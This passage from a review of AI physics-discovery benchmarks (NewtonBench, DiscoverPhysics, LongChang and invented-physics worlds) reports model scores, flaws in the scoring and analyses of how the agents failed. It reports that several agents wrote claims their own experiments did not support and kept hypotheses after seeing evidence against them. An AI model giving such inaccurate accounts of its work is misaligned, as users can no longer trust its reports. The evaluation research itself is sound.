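When the values are large, predictions that are always twice too high give an error of about 0.69. When the values are much smaller than 1, the added 1 makes even serious mistakes produce only a small error. In one published run on the easy gravity law, the constant was $6.674 \times 10^{-5}$, so two objects of mass 30 at a distance of 3 attract each other with a force of 0.0116. The inverse-square formula with the same constant gives 0.0067, which is 42% too low, yet the two logarithms differ by only 0.005, compared with 0.55 without the added 1.

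Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, found other gaps when they rescored 576 runs of their own. The scoring program skips any case for which a submitted formula returns no number. One formula for Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes between materials, returned a number for only 770 of 4,259 valid cases and still received a finite error of 0.957. The program also ignores plus and minus signs, and two formulas with wrong signs had errors below 0.1. By itself, a low prediction error on NewtonBench is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the law.

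### Results

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025, with four runs of each task. The table gives symbolic accuracy for six of the models. The last column shows the score when the model could also run Python code.

| Model | All tasks | Easy laws, direct setting | Hard laws, complex system | All tasks, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 90.3% | 40.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 63.7% |
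| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% | 89.6% | 4.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 93.1% | 5.6% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% | 88.2% | 2.8% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 16.7% | 0.7% | 18.9% |

Three models in the study, including GPT-4.1, answer without first writing out long reasoning, and all three scored below 10% without Python. The reasoning models did far better and wrote more as the tasks got harder. GPT-5 produced about 7,400 tokens (pieces of words) per task in the easiest group and 36,000 in the hardest. The reasoning models could evidently infer an unfamiliar law from direct measurements of its output, but most of them almost never succeeded when a hard law was combined with a complex system.

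Average accuracy ranged from 18% for the Bose–Einstein distribution to 54% for the speed of sound. The experimental setup sometimes mattered more than the law. For heat transfer, where the textbook law gives the heat needed to warm an object, models found 68% of the laws in the direct setting and 3.3% in the complex system. GPT-5 solved nearly all the direct versions, but in the complex system it solved 50% of the easy laws, 25% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The number of steps cannot fully explain this drop, because models still solved about 32% of the tasks in the complex gravity system, which contains 22 helper operations compared with 10 for heat transfer.

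Good predictions often came from formulas with the wrong form. The medium versions of Hooke's law are sums of two terms with different powers of the spring's stretch $x$, such as $2k_1x^2 + k_2x$. In the direct setting, GPT-5's prediction error on these laws rounded to zero, but the judge accepted only 25% of its formulas. PySR, a symbolic regression program, made predictions about as accurate as those of the reasoning models in the direct setting, but it found the right form less often than any of them.

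More recent scores come from smaller models. In November 2026, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, by Yu, Feng and colleagues, reported 46.6% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 37.7% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and 66.5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. Muse-Glimmer-30B's score roughly equals that of Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier. None of the three models exceeded 12.5% on hard laws in complex systems. These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

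Yu and colleagues also examined how the agents failed. In about a quarter of 243 runs, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made claims that its own measurements did not support. In 15.7%, it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. The team then added a program that records every hypothesis and marks each measurement as supporting or contradicting it. The program also has the model propose four candidates at a time and review all the evidence before its final answer. Scores rose to 60.9%, 53.0% and 72.1% with the same models, so part of the shortfall came from how the agents handled evidence they already had.

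### Slight noise and a code tool

Most of the tests use noise-free measurements. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of random noise on only one model, GPT-5-mini. Its accuracy fell by 12–16% at a noise level of just 0.0001 and fell further as they raised the noise towards 0.1, while the prediction error stayed fairly stable. Wiemann and Smith say that minimal noise halved performance, which overstates the effect at the lowest noise level.

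Noise this small should not hide most of these laws in the direct setting. If it amounts to one part in 10,000, it is far smaller than the 1.4% difference between $r^2$ and $r^{2.02}$ when the distance doubles. A more likely reason is that exact data make wrong formulas easy to reject. In the noise-free version, the agent is told in its prompt that the data are perfectly accurate, so any mismatch rules out a formula. When the measurements are noisy, the agent can attribute a small mismatch to the noise and keep a formula that is nearly right. The helper equations might also magnify the noise in the more complex systems.

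Access to Python had opposite effects on weak and strong models. GPT-4.1 gained 13 percentage points, and two of its runs on the easy gravity law show why. Without Python, it measured forces of $3.337 \times 10^{-5}$ at distance 4 and $1.180 \times 10^{-5}$ at distance 8. Doubling the distance therefore reduced the force by a factor of 2.83, or $2^{1.5}$, whereas an inverse-square law would give a factor of 4. GPT-4.1 submitted the textbook inverse-square law anyway. In a run with Python, it tried 71 exponents, found that 1.5 fitted best and gave the correct law.

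All six models that had scored above 40% without Python did worse with it. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points, which is close to the variation between runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost 10. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 16.7% to 22.2% on hard laws in complex systems.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models used Python to refine an early guess and stopped looking for better ones. About 69% of GPT-5-mini's code calls fitted functions to data. In one heat-transfer task without Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed that doubling an input multiplied the heat by about 5.7, and worked out an exponent of 2.5. With Python, it tested a series of formulas with whole-number exponents, ran out of turns and submitted the textbook law.

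The team's wider evidence for this explanation is thin, and they describe it as correlational. They counted words in the written reasoning of two models, taking words such as "perhaps" and "but" as signs of exploration and "verify" and "test" as signs of refinement. Gemini 2.5 Flash used a smaller share of exploratory words when it could run code. But a careful scientist might also write "verify" or "test" while rejecting a bad idea, so the count is a poor guide to what the model was doing.

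The limit on turns may also have contributed. In the version Mandve and Fernando ran, experiments and Python calls share the same ten turns, so calculations leave fewer turns for experiments. All 11 models in the original study took fewer measurements when they had Python. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell from 23 to 14 and it used 8.5 turns per task, while GPT-5's fell from 29 to 25 and it used 5.3 turns.

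Mandve and Fernando tried to keep the model from committing to a law too early by separating measurement from writing the law. A program chose most of the measurements, and the model then wrote its final law in a fresh prompt that contained the data and any draft. On medium laws in the direct setting, GPT-4.1 with Python found 43.1% this way, compared with 37.5% for the ordinary agent, and it needed about 9 measurements instead of 43. However, only two of the 12 areas of physics improved, and random measurements worked about as well as cleverly chosen ones. The program also gave the model automatic estimates of the exponents, so the separation itself may not explain the improvement.

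### How new the altered laws are

Wiemann and Smith object that NewtonBench changes the parameters of known laws but keeps their functional family, the general type of formula. The published list supports this for most of the easy laws, since about four in five differ from the originals only in their exponents (counting a dropped variable as having an exponent of zero). An agent can solve many of these by assuming the law is a product of powers and measuring each exponent in turn.

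The objection only partly applies to the harder laws. About half of the 36 hard ones change more than exponents. They replace products with sums, as in the gravity example, or swap one function for another. One hard version of the Bose–Einstein distribution has a logarithm where the original has an exponential. The objection does apply to the setup around the laws, because every task names the relevant quantities and no hidden object or extra force affects the measurements.

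Some of the altered laws match formulas already known in physics. The Bose–Einstein distribution has the form $1/(e^{C\omega/T} - 1)$, where $\omega$ is the frequency. One easy mutation changes the $-1$ to $+1$, which gives the form of the Fermi–Dirac distribution, the textbook law for electrons. An easy mutation of the speed-of-sound law removes $\gamma$ and leaves $v = \sqrt{RT/M}$, which is equivalent to Newton's formula before Laplace corrected it.

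Snell's law provides a subtler case. It gives the angle of the refracted light as

$$\theta_2 = \arcsin\!\left(\frac{n_1 \sin\theta_1}{n_2}\right),$$

where $\theta_1$ is the incoming angle, $n_1$ and $n_2$ describe the two materials, and both angles start from the line perpendicular to the surface. A medium-level mutation produces $\theta_2 = \arccos(n_1\cos\theta_1/n_2)$. This is exactly the real law with both angles measured from the surface itself. An easy mutation replaces only the arcsine with an arccosine, which is the real law with only the outgoing angle measured from the surface. If the real angle is 19.5°, the "altered" one is 70.5°. A third version swaps $n_1$ and $n_2$, which amounts to exchanging the labels on the two materials.

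Familiarity did not always make such laws easy to find. In the direct setting, GPT-5 found only 33% of the easy Bose–Einstein laws, although one of the three appears in standard textbooks on statistical physics. It found 67% of the hard ones. The "easy" label is based on the number of mutations and does not reliably predict how well a model will do.

Zheng and colleagues support their claim about memory with the test in which models received no data and scored zero. In one example, they told GPT-4.1 that the law of gravity had changed, and it guessed $m_1m_2/r^3$, but the hidden law was $(m_1m_2)^2/r^{1.5}$. The test shows that the models couldn't guess which alteration the team had chosen, but it doesn't measure how much memory helps once they have data. An agent that finds that the $-1$ formula fails can try the $+1$ formula it already knows and confirm it with measurements. Newer models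 may also have seen the altered laws, because the paper lists all 108.

The claim to scientific relevance also needs qualifying, because the team itself rates only 70 of the 108 laws as physically admissible. Another 14 break a basic symmetry. Under $G'm_1/r^2$, for example, the force depends on which object counts as the first, so the two objects no longer pull on each other equally. The remaining 24 have more serious faults, including several heat-transfer laws that require an unlimited amount of heat as the temperature change shrinks to zero. Some of the admissible laws are also odd. Under the hard gravity law, an object with almost no mass would still feel a pull of about $G'm_1^2/r^{1.5}$.

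NewtonBench has 108 laws, slightly fewer than the 128 in LSR-Synth and far fewer than the 5,000 problems in PhysSymbol, a collection of synthetic equations. A computer could mutate expression trees without limit, but the team chose each alteration and designed each experimental system by hand to keep the physics sensible. Adding problems would therefore require either more manual work or a lower standard of plausibility. This trade-off between scale and plausibility is milder in NewtonBench than in earlier tests.

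The benchmark also has no tasks with the original laws. If GPT-5 fails to find an altered heat-transfer law in a complex system, the model's score doesn't show whether it would have found the real law with the same equipment.

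## Simulated worlds with unfamiliar forces: DiscoverPhysics and LongChang

In NewtonBench, the agent knows which quantities matter and has to find how they combine. In two benchmarks from 2026, it gets less information. In DiscoverPhysics, published in May, the agent watches particles move and has to work out what is pushing them, which may include particles it can't see. In LongChang, published in October, the agent enters a simulated room in which one law of physics may have changed. Nobody tells it about the change or asks it to look for laws.

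### Sources, probes and hidden particles

The public worlds in DiscoverPhysics are two-dimensional and contain between 2 and 35 particles. A simulator moves the particles forward in small steps of time by adding up the forces between every pair. In symbols, the force that particle $j$ exerts on particle $i$ is

$$\mathbf{F} = f(r, q_i, q_j, t)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and points along the line between the two particles, so the force always acts along that line. The size of the force, $f$, can depend on the distance $r$ between the particles, their charges $q_i$ and $q_j$, and the time $t$. A charge here is any property that affects how strongly a particle interacts, so for gravity the charge is mass.

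Each particle has a source charge, which sets how strongly it generates the force, and a response charge, which sets how strongly it responds to the force from others. In real gravity, mass serves as both charges, so the Moon pulls on the Earth as hard as the Earth pulls on the Moon. Separating the two allows one-sided forces. For example, a probe with no source charge responds to the other particles without exerting a force on them.

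An agent that assumes all attraction is mutual will therefore make mistakes. The world named "ether" has a heavy anchor at the centre, 20 particles in a ring around it and five probes. Only the anchor generates a force, and a constant push in one direction also acts on the other particles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the anchor's pull correctly but missed the push. It also reported that all 26 particles attract one another. By the model's own figures, the anchor was about $10^{15}$ times heavier than a ring particle, so the model could not have measured the ring's pull. That part of the answer almost certainly leaked in from its knowledge of real gravity.

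Three of the simpler worlds have a fixed source of strength $p_1$ and one moving particle with inertia $p_2$. They differ in the acceleration towards the source:

$$\text{gravity:}\quad a = \frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{1}{2\pi r}$$

$$\text{screened gravity:}\quad a = \frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{K_1(r/\lambda)}{2\pi\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 2$$

$$\text{oscillating force:}\quad a = \frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{5\cos(\pi t/2)}{2\pi r}$$

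The first is the form gravity would take in two dimensions, where its influence spreads over the circumference of a circle instead of the surface of a sphere. In the second, $K_1$ is a standard function that behaves like $1/r$ at short distances and decays exponentially beyond the screening length $\lambda$. In the third, the force is attractive at first, is zero at $t = 1$ and is fully repulsive at $t = 2$.

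Screening is easy to miss at close range. The table gives the first two accelerations as multiples of $p_1/(2\pi p_2)$:

| Distance | Gravity | Screened gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.006 |

Between distances 1 and 2, the screened force falls by a factor of 2.75, about the same as a $1/r^{1.5}$ force. Between 4 and 8, it falls by a factor of 11. DeepSeek-R1 submitted a $1/r^{1.5}$ law for this world, the law an agent would infer from the shorter distances alone.

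Other worlds hide some of the sources or their properties. In "dark matter", the agent sees 20 particles and controls five probes, but ten invisible particles also pull on the probes. In "three species", the agent sees all 30 sources but can't see that they belong to three groups, with strengths of 1, 3 and −2 (negative means repulsive). From far away their forces merge into one overall pull, so the agent has to place a probe close to individual particles to find the groups.

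### Experiments and the pass rule

The agent learns at the start that it is in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours, and that its job is to discover them. It then has up to 16 rounds. In a typical experiment, it chooses the particles' starting positions, speeds and charges, and when to measure them. The simulator returns positions and velocities, with noise in the positions equal to about 5% of their usual variation. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's constants to the data so far.

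At the end, the agent submits a short explanation in words and a law written as Python code. The law may contain up to five adjustable constants, which the benchmark fits to the agent's own observations. The benchmark then uses the fitted law to predict new trajectories and divides the mean squared error by the variance of those trajectories. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, uses a human-written rubric to mark the explanation out of 10. For screened gravity, full marks require the exponential weakening, a screening length between about 1 and 4, and the correct roles of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

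An attempt passes if its normalised error is below 0.1 and its explanation is nearly perfect, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the errors are squared, the error limit is looser than it sounds and allows a typical miss of up to about 32% of the trajectories' standard deviation.

Wiemann and Smith tested 11 models on 22 worlds, half of which they keep private, with five attempts at each world. The table shows six of the models:

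| Model | Mean explanation score | Normalised error (geometric mean) | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% | 0% |

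An error above 1 is worse than the error from always guessing the particles' average position. The best result was half the worlds, counting a world as passed if any of five attempts passed. In a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed about one world in four. Both leading models ran at their default reasoning settings and have since had successors.

### One failed run

Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in the oscillating world both began with a broad sweep of starting positions and measurement times. In the first, the model found that the probe's velocity rose and fell. It then measured over much longer times, concluded that the force itself depended on time, checked this with a fit and submitted the right law after four rounds.

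In the second run, the model guessed a steady $1/r$ force from the early part of the motion. It then designed experiments at very short times, when the guess is almost correct. At $t = 0.1$, for example, the oscillating force still has 98.8% of its initial strength. In the third round it asked for a fit, which failed with an error. In the fourth it measured at even shorter times, and in the fifth it submitted the steady $1/r$ law with 11 rounds left.

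The model had found how the force depends on distance, but its later experiments could only confirm that part, because it never measured long enough to see the force reverse. This resembles Yuan and Liu's circular orbit, where extra recordings of the same motion cannot identify the law, but here the model chose the uninformative experiments itself.

Wiemann and Smith used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify every run on the public worlds in which the two leading models, Opus 4.7 itself and GPT-5.5, missed the error threshold. Opus 4.7 had 30 such failures, and the most common cause, with eight cases, was a lack of experiments that could separate rival explanations. GPT-5.5 had 20 failures, only one of which had this cause. In nine it never considered the right kind of law, and in eight its code broke down when particles came close together. The classification is rough because it gives each run a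 single cause and one of the models under study made the judgements.

### Chosen experiments, random experiments and noise

To measure how much the choice of experiments matters, Wiemann and Smith also ran a version in which a program picked the starting positions at random and the agent only analysed the results and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. The less capable open models did about equally well either way. That could mean they chose poor experiments, or that they couldn't analyse data well enough to benefit from better ones, and the comparison can't distinguish between these weaknesses.

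The leading models also used extra rounds differently. With 2, 4 or 8 rounds, GPT-5.5 had lower errors and better explanations than Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's explanations and pass rate stopped improving noticeably after four rounds, although its error continued to fall. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures up to 16 rounds, and at 16 it overtook GPT-5.5 on explanations and pass rate. Wiemann and Smith think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's constants.

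The tests with heavier noise covered two worlds. In screened gravity, explanation scores collapsed once noise exceeded 20%, but in the ether world, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50% noise. The number of particles probably accounts for much of this difference. The screened world has one moving particle, while the ether world has 20 ring particles, and the constant push acts on all of them. Averaging 20 independent readings reduces random error by a factor of about 4.5.

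Claude Opus 4.7 also changed its methods. In one run at 50% noise, two identical experiments gave very different positions, and the model considered whether the cause was noise or chaotic motion. It calculated an expected movement of about 0.01 over half a unit of time, against noise of perhaps 3, and planned longer experiments with repeated trials. Far less noise lowered accuracy on NewtonBench, but that test used a weaker model and a judge that required exact exponents.

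### Predicting well and explaining well

DiscoverPhysics scores prediction and explanation separately, and the two scores can diverge. On the public worlds, GPT-5.5 met the error threshold in 64% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45%. But Claude Opus 4.7 passed more often over all 22 worlds, because a pass also requires a good explanation. Their mean explanation scores, 0.61 and 0.59, are too close to show that either model understood more.

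Later work by Yu and colleagues shows more clearly that a model's predictions can improve without its explanations of the physics improving. They ran their program for recording hypotheses and evidence on the 11 public worlds. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the program cut the normalised prediction error tenfold, from 0.121 to 0.012, while the mean explanation score went from 0.54 to 0.51.

The dark matter world shows how this can happen. No run by either leading model proposed hidden particles. Claude Opus 4.7 made the visible particles stronger until their pull at a distance matched the data. GPT-5.5 used a general pull towards the centre, like that of a spring, in place of the hidden particles. Its law had five adjustable constants and still failed badly on new trajectories, but the same approach could produce good predictions in an easier world.

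A model can also identify the correct law and still predict motion poorly. In one run in the screened world, Claude Opus 4.7 found the correct function but fixed its overall strength in the code at the wrong value. Only the screening length could still be adjusted, so the fitting program compensated by moving it from the correct 0.5 to 0.275. In the world with an inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs identified the law but missed the error threshold. One of the new trajectories goes straight through the source, where the formula gives an infinite force. The simulator limits the force there with a small correction, but the agents' code handled the collision differently, and one version sent the particle 252 units away. A high prediction error in this world is therefore poor evidence that the model misunderstood the force.

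The explanation score has faults of its own. Another public world uses a fractional Laplacian. The Laplacian is the mathematical operator that links a field to its sources in ordinary gravity, and the fractional version raises it to a power $\alpha$. In two dimensions the resulting force is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{r^{3-2\alpha}},$$

so $\alpha = 1$ gives $1/r$ and $\alpha = 1/2$ gives $1/r^2$, with a constant of $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.159$. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16, and its mean squared error on new trajectories was only 0.0005. The judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional operator, and wrongly associated an inverse-square force with the ordinary Laplacian in two dimensions.

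The constant and the tiny error suggest that $\alpha$ is 1/2 in this world. If so, Qwen3.5 stated the force correctly. No experiment with the two particles could have shown whether the force came from a fractional operator or was an inverse-square law, so the rubric required a distinction that the evidence could not support. Some of the gap between prediction and explanation would then be due to the rubric's wording.

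A judge from the Claude family might also favour Claude's explanations. Wiemann and Smith point out that the judge rated GPT-5.5 higher at three of the four limits on rounds, which makes a simple bias unlikely.

Other teams have tried to improve explanations by changing how the agent works. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had the agent maintain several rival causal models. The agent chooses experiments on which the rivals' predictions disagree most, and records each prediction before running the experiment. On the public worlds, this raised GPT-5.5's mean explanation score from 52% to 75% and its single-attempt pass rate from 7% to 56%, with fewer experiments. Prediction error fell about a hundredfold. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 2% to 38%. The models' ability to reason about forces had not changed, so much of their earlier failure must have come from how they searched.

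*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but smaller trial. After every experiment, the agent checks whether anything new has happened and which conditions it has not yet explored. It discovered a hidden law that other agents missed because they kept sampling familiar conditions. This is one worked example, but the checks address the same mistake the agent made in the failed run in the oscillating world.

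### A room without an assignment

All these agents were told that there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that instruction. Its benchmark, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and tells it to explore freely and report what it learns. The model has up to 100 turns, in which it can push, throw, hold and move objects, wait, or build its own equipment, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

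One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics and serves as a control. Each of the others changes one law. In one scene, a free object of mass $m$ falls with acceleration

$$a = g_0\sqrt{\frac{m_0}{m}},$$

where $g_0$ is ordinary gravity and $m_0$ is a reference mass, so a ball four times heavier accelerates half as fast. In another, momentum $p$ depends on speed $v$ as

$$p = \frac{mv}{1 - v^2/v_{\max}^2}, \qquad v_{\max} = 2.2.$$

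No force can push an object past a speed of 2.2. At a speed of 1.1, the object needs a third more momentum than usual, and at 2.0 it needs nearly six times the usual amount.

The changes in other scenes are more like game rules. Two balls swap colours when they touch. Every third collision between the red and blue balls sends both upwards. Twelve seconds after the red ball is launched, a green ball copies its launch velocity. In Scene 15, a steady force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any movable object switches the force off for ten seconds.

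A report counts as a discovery if it passes two checks by another language model, GPT-6.1-Sol. The law must be correct, including which objects it affects, what triggers it and any constants that the tested model could have measured. The recorded experiments must also support every claim in the report. In Scene 15, the report has to include the pause, its length and the fact that launching a different object also causes it, as well as the red ball's drift north. The final report may contain only interpretations that the tested model wrote down while exploring, which prevents it from inventing an explanation afterwards.

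### Why only one model made discoveries

Yang and colleagues tested 12 models. Their percentages correspond to three runs of each altered scene, or 42 runs per model. GPT-6-Astra made discoveries in seven of its 42 runs, and the other 11 models made none. The two checks show different reasons for failure:

| Model | Correct law | Supported report | Discovery | Mean turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
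| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

Claude-Opus-5 identified the law in seven runs and GPT-6-Astra in eight, but none of Claude-Opus-5's reports passed the evidence check. GPT-6-Astra appears to be the only model that made discoveries, but that result depends on this check, which seven of the 12 models failed every time.

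There are two reasons to be cautious about that check. First, a single unsupported claim fails a report, so a model that runs more experiments and draws more conclusions has more chances to fail, and Claude-Opus-5 used more than twice as many turns as GPT-6-Astra. Second, the judge comes from the same company as the winning model, and Yang and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human ones. A bias towards reports in a familiar style could explain part of the difference, though the check rejected most reports from GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model.

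The control scene suggests that the judge's strictness about unsupported claims was justified. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on ordinary physics, many for inventing an anomaly. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, concluded that a grey tile had lower friction because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, and its different starting speeds could explain the result. The judge rejected none of the control reports from GPT-6-Astra or Claude-Opus-5.

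When GPT-6-Astra failed, it had mostly stopped after finding only part of the law. In one report on a scene where red balls attract each other, it established the attraction between the balls it had tested, but not how the force changes with distance or whether it applies to other red balls. It usually stopped after about 40 turns. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 turns, it still used about 41 and made six discoveries, compared with seven under the lower limit.

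Two runs in Scene 15 show that a successful investigation requires changing plans to follow up on unexpected observations. GPT-6-Astra was preparing a collision test and holding the blue ball when the red one began to move by itself. It postponed the test, measured how long the red ball took to restart after a push, and found that pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

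A model that notices an oddity still has to work out which of several explanations is right. In the scene where colours change on contact, a red and a blue ball collided twice, and their colours changed and then changed back. The balls could be exchanging colours, or each one could be flipping between red and blue whenever it is hit. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, which would both have turned blue under the second rule, but they stayed red.

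Building equipment may have helped GPT-6-Astra, which made seven discoveries with it and two without. But with only 42 runs in each condition, chance could account for much of that difference. Yang and colleagues also had a model use lessons from earlier explorations to design three harder scenes, one of which combined the northward force with the delayed copying. GPT-6-Astra made no discoveries in these scenes. Its reports passed the evidence check but missed the timing or the conditions of the new laws.

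### Being told that the laws may differ

The prompt in DiscoverPhysics warns the agent about unfamiliar physics before its first experiment, while a model in LongChang has to work out from what it sees that the physics is unfamiliar. Their pass rates can't show how much the warning helps, because the models, worlds and scoring rules all differ. Yang and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving GPT-6-Astra a discovery task in the same scenes. They told it that there might or might not be rules beyond ordinary physics, and gave it a clue for each scene.

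Discoveries rose from 7 to 12 of 42 runs, and the average exploration fell from 39 turns to 31. The guidance probably helped, but a gap of five runs is small enough to arise by chance. The test also changed three things at once, so any gain could have come from the assigned task, the warning or the clue. Even with all three, GPT-6-Astra failed in 30 runs, so the missing warning can explain only part of the low score, and working out the complete law was the larger obstacle.

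An agent warned that the laws may be unfamiliar must still work out which observations matter. In one dark matter run, Claude Opus 4.7 knew the laws might be unfamiliar and measured an acceleration near the sources 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, but it attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In two runs with three species of particle, it worked out from the data that the particles had different strengths, then dismissed the result as overfitting, or mistaking noise in the data for a real pattern.

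Agents also overlook unexpected information outside physics. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a test of operating simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they found solutions in about 80% of runs and used them in 37% to 50%. Some agents may have avoided an answer that looked like cheating, but that would not explain ignoring a ball that rolls north by itself.

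A model that enters an ordinary-looking room without a warning can reasonably start by assuming ordinary physics. It makes a mistake if it still treats the motion as normal after seeing the red ball restart. A warned model has less excuse for using a textbook law without checking it, so an announced change gives a cleaner test of inference from evidence. An unannounced change also tests whether the model recognises that there is something to infer.

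## Invented physics described in everyday words: F = mv, Aristotle and Decay World

Zhang's study of invented worlds tells the model that the physics may be unfamiliar, as DiscoverPhysics does. But here the model reads 10 to 12 short descriptions of what a careful observer would see, instead of running experiments or seeing particle positions. It has to explain these observations without using the usual vocabulary of physics.

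Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times in each of three worlds, 45 trials in all. In the first world, force sets an object's speed. The second follows the physics of Aristotle. In the third, called Decay World, measured quantities shrink by 1% a second.

### Four stages and a locked marking scheme

Each trial has four stages. The model first proposes the smallest set of rules that explains every observation. It then makes the rules operational by defining the terms, saying where each rule applies and dealing with borderline cases. Next it predicts the outcomes of five new situations, and finally it reviews its own work. Each stage is a new session, and only the text of the earlier answers carries over.

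This makes it easier to see where a trial went wrong, but the stages are not independent. The model predicts from its own second-stage rules, so if it dropped one, it may reason correctly from the rest and still predict the wrong thing.

In the F = mv world, the banned words are velocity, acceleration, inertia, momentum, mass, gravity, friction and energy. Physicists' names and the equation $F = ma$ are also banned. The ban is meant to stop a model from using familiar terms to bring in a theory it already knows. It applies even to denials, so a model that writes "there is no acceleration" fails the first stage, while "the pace does not increase" is acceptable. A model can therefore fail the first stage for not following the wording instructions, even if its physics is correct.

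Before running each world, Zhang locked the prompts, expected answers and pass criteria in a file with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a single character. This prevents an examiner from quietly relaxing the criteria after seeing the results, but it can't correct a mistake in the answer key.

Two language models, one from the Claude family and one from OpenAI, mark every answer separately. If they disagree on more than 25% of the answers in a world, a human reviews all the disagreements and decides the final marks. This happened in all three worlds. The human did not review answers on which the models agreed.

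### Pushing, falling and letting go when F = mv

The hidden rule of the first world can be written as

$$v = \frac{F}{m}.$$

Under $F = mv$, a block pulled with a steady force moves at a constant speed from the first instant. Doubling the force doubles the speed, and doubling the block's mass halves it. When the pull ends, $F$ is zero, so the block stops at once. If weight is proportional to mass, the mass cancels, and a boulder and a pebble fall side by side at the same constant speed. A stone released from a moving hand drops straight down because nothing is pushing it forward any more.

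The observations rule out drag, the most obvious alternative to the altered law. In the real world, the speed of an object pulled through honey depends on the force because resistance quickly balances the pull. But in the observations, a block in open space, touching nothing, still moves at a steady speed when pushed and stops when the push ends.

To pass the first stage, a model's rules must meet six conditions:

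- An object's pace depends on the push acting on it at that moment.
- A greater push gives a greater pace.
- Under the same push, a heavier object moves more slowly.
- An object reaches full pace as soon as the push begins and stops as soon as it ends.
- Heavy and light objects fall at the same unchanging pace.
- Pushes in the same direction add, and opposite pushes subtract.

The first and fourth conditions exclude Newton's law, under which a push builds up speed and a moving object coasts. The second and third are looser than the equation because they require only "greater" and "more slowly". A rule in which speed grew with the square root of the push could satisfy all six conditions as worded, even though in the observations doubling the push exactly doubles the speed.

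The five predictions test the rule more sharply. In this table, the right-hand column assumes a start from rest and no friction or air resistance:

| Situation | F = mv | Newton's law |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after 20 seconds of steady pushing, compared with 10 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time to fall from a tower twice as tall | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| Time for a block twice as heavy to cover the same distance | 2 times | 1.41 times |
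| Ball thrown off a cliff | Lands directly below | Lands further out |
| One side lets go in a tug-of-war | Full pace at once | Gradual speeding up |

### How the models did

To pass fully, a model must succeed in the first three stages. In the first two worlds, it must also organise its rules well, which means not giving too many, not repeating any, not inventing mechanisms, and giving some indication of which rules follow from others.

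| Model | F = mv | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All models | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All models, ignoring organisation | 9 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-5.5 got the physics of the F = mv world right in all five trials. It failed three of them only because its rules were badly organised. The score for organisation is very sensitive to the prompt. Full passes in the F = mv world rose from 1 to 6 out of 15 after Zhang added a paragraph asking for the smallest set of rules, according to *PhysLit* by dongzhang84, Zhang's public repository for the project. Claude Opus 4.7 found acceptable rules every time, but in two of its rewrites it lost or distorted a rule.

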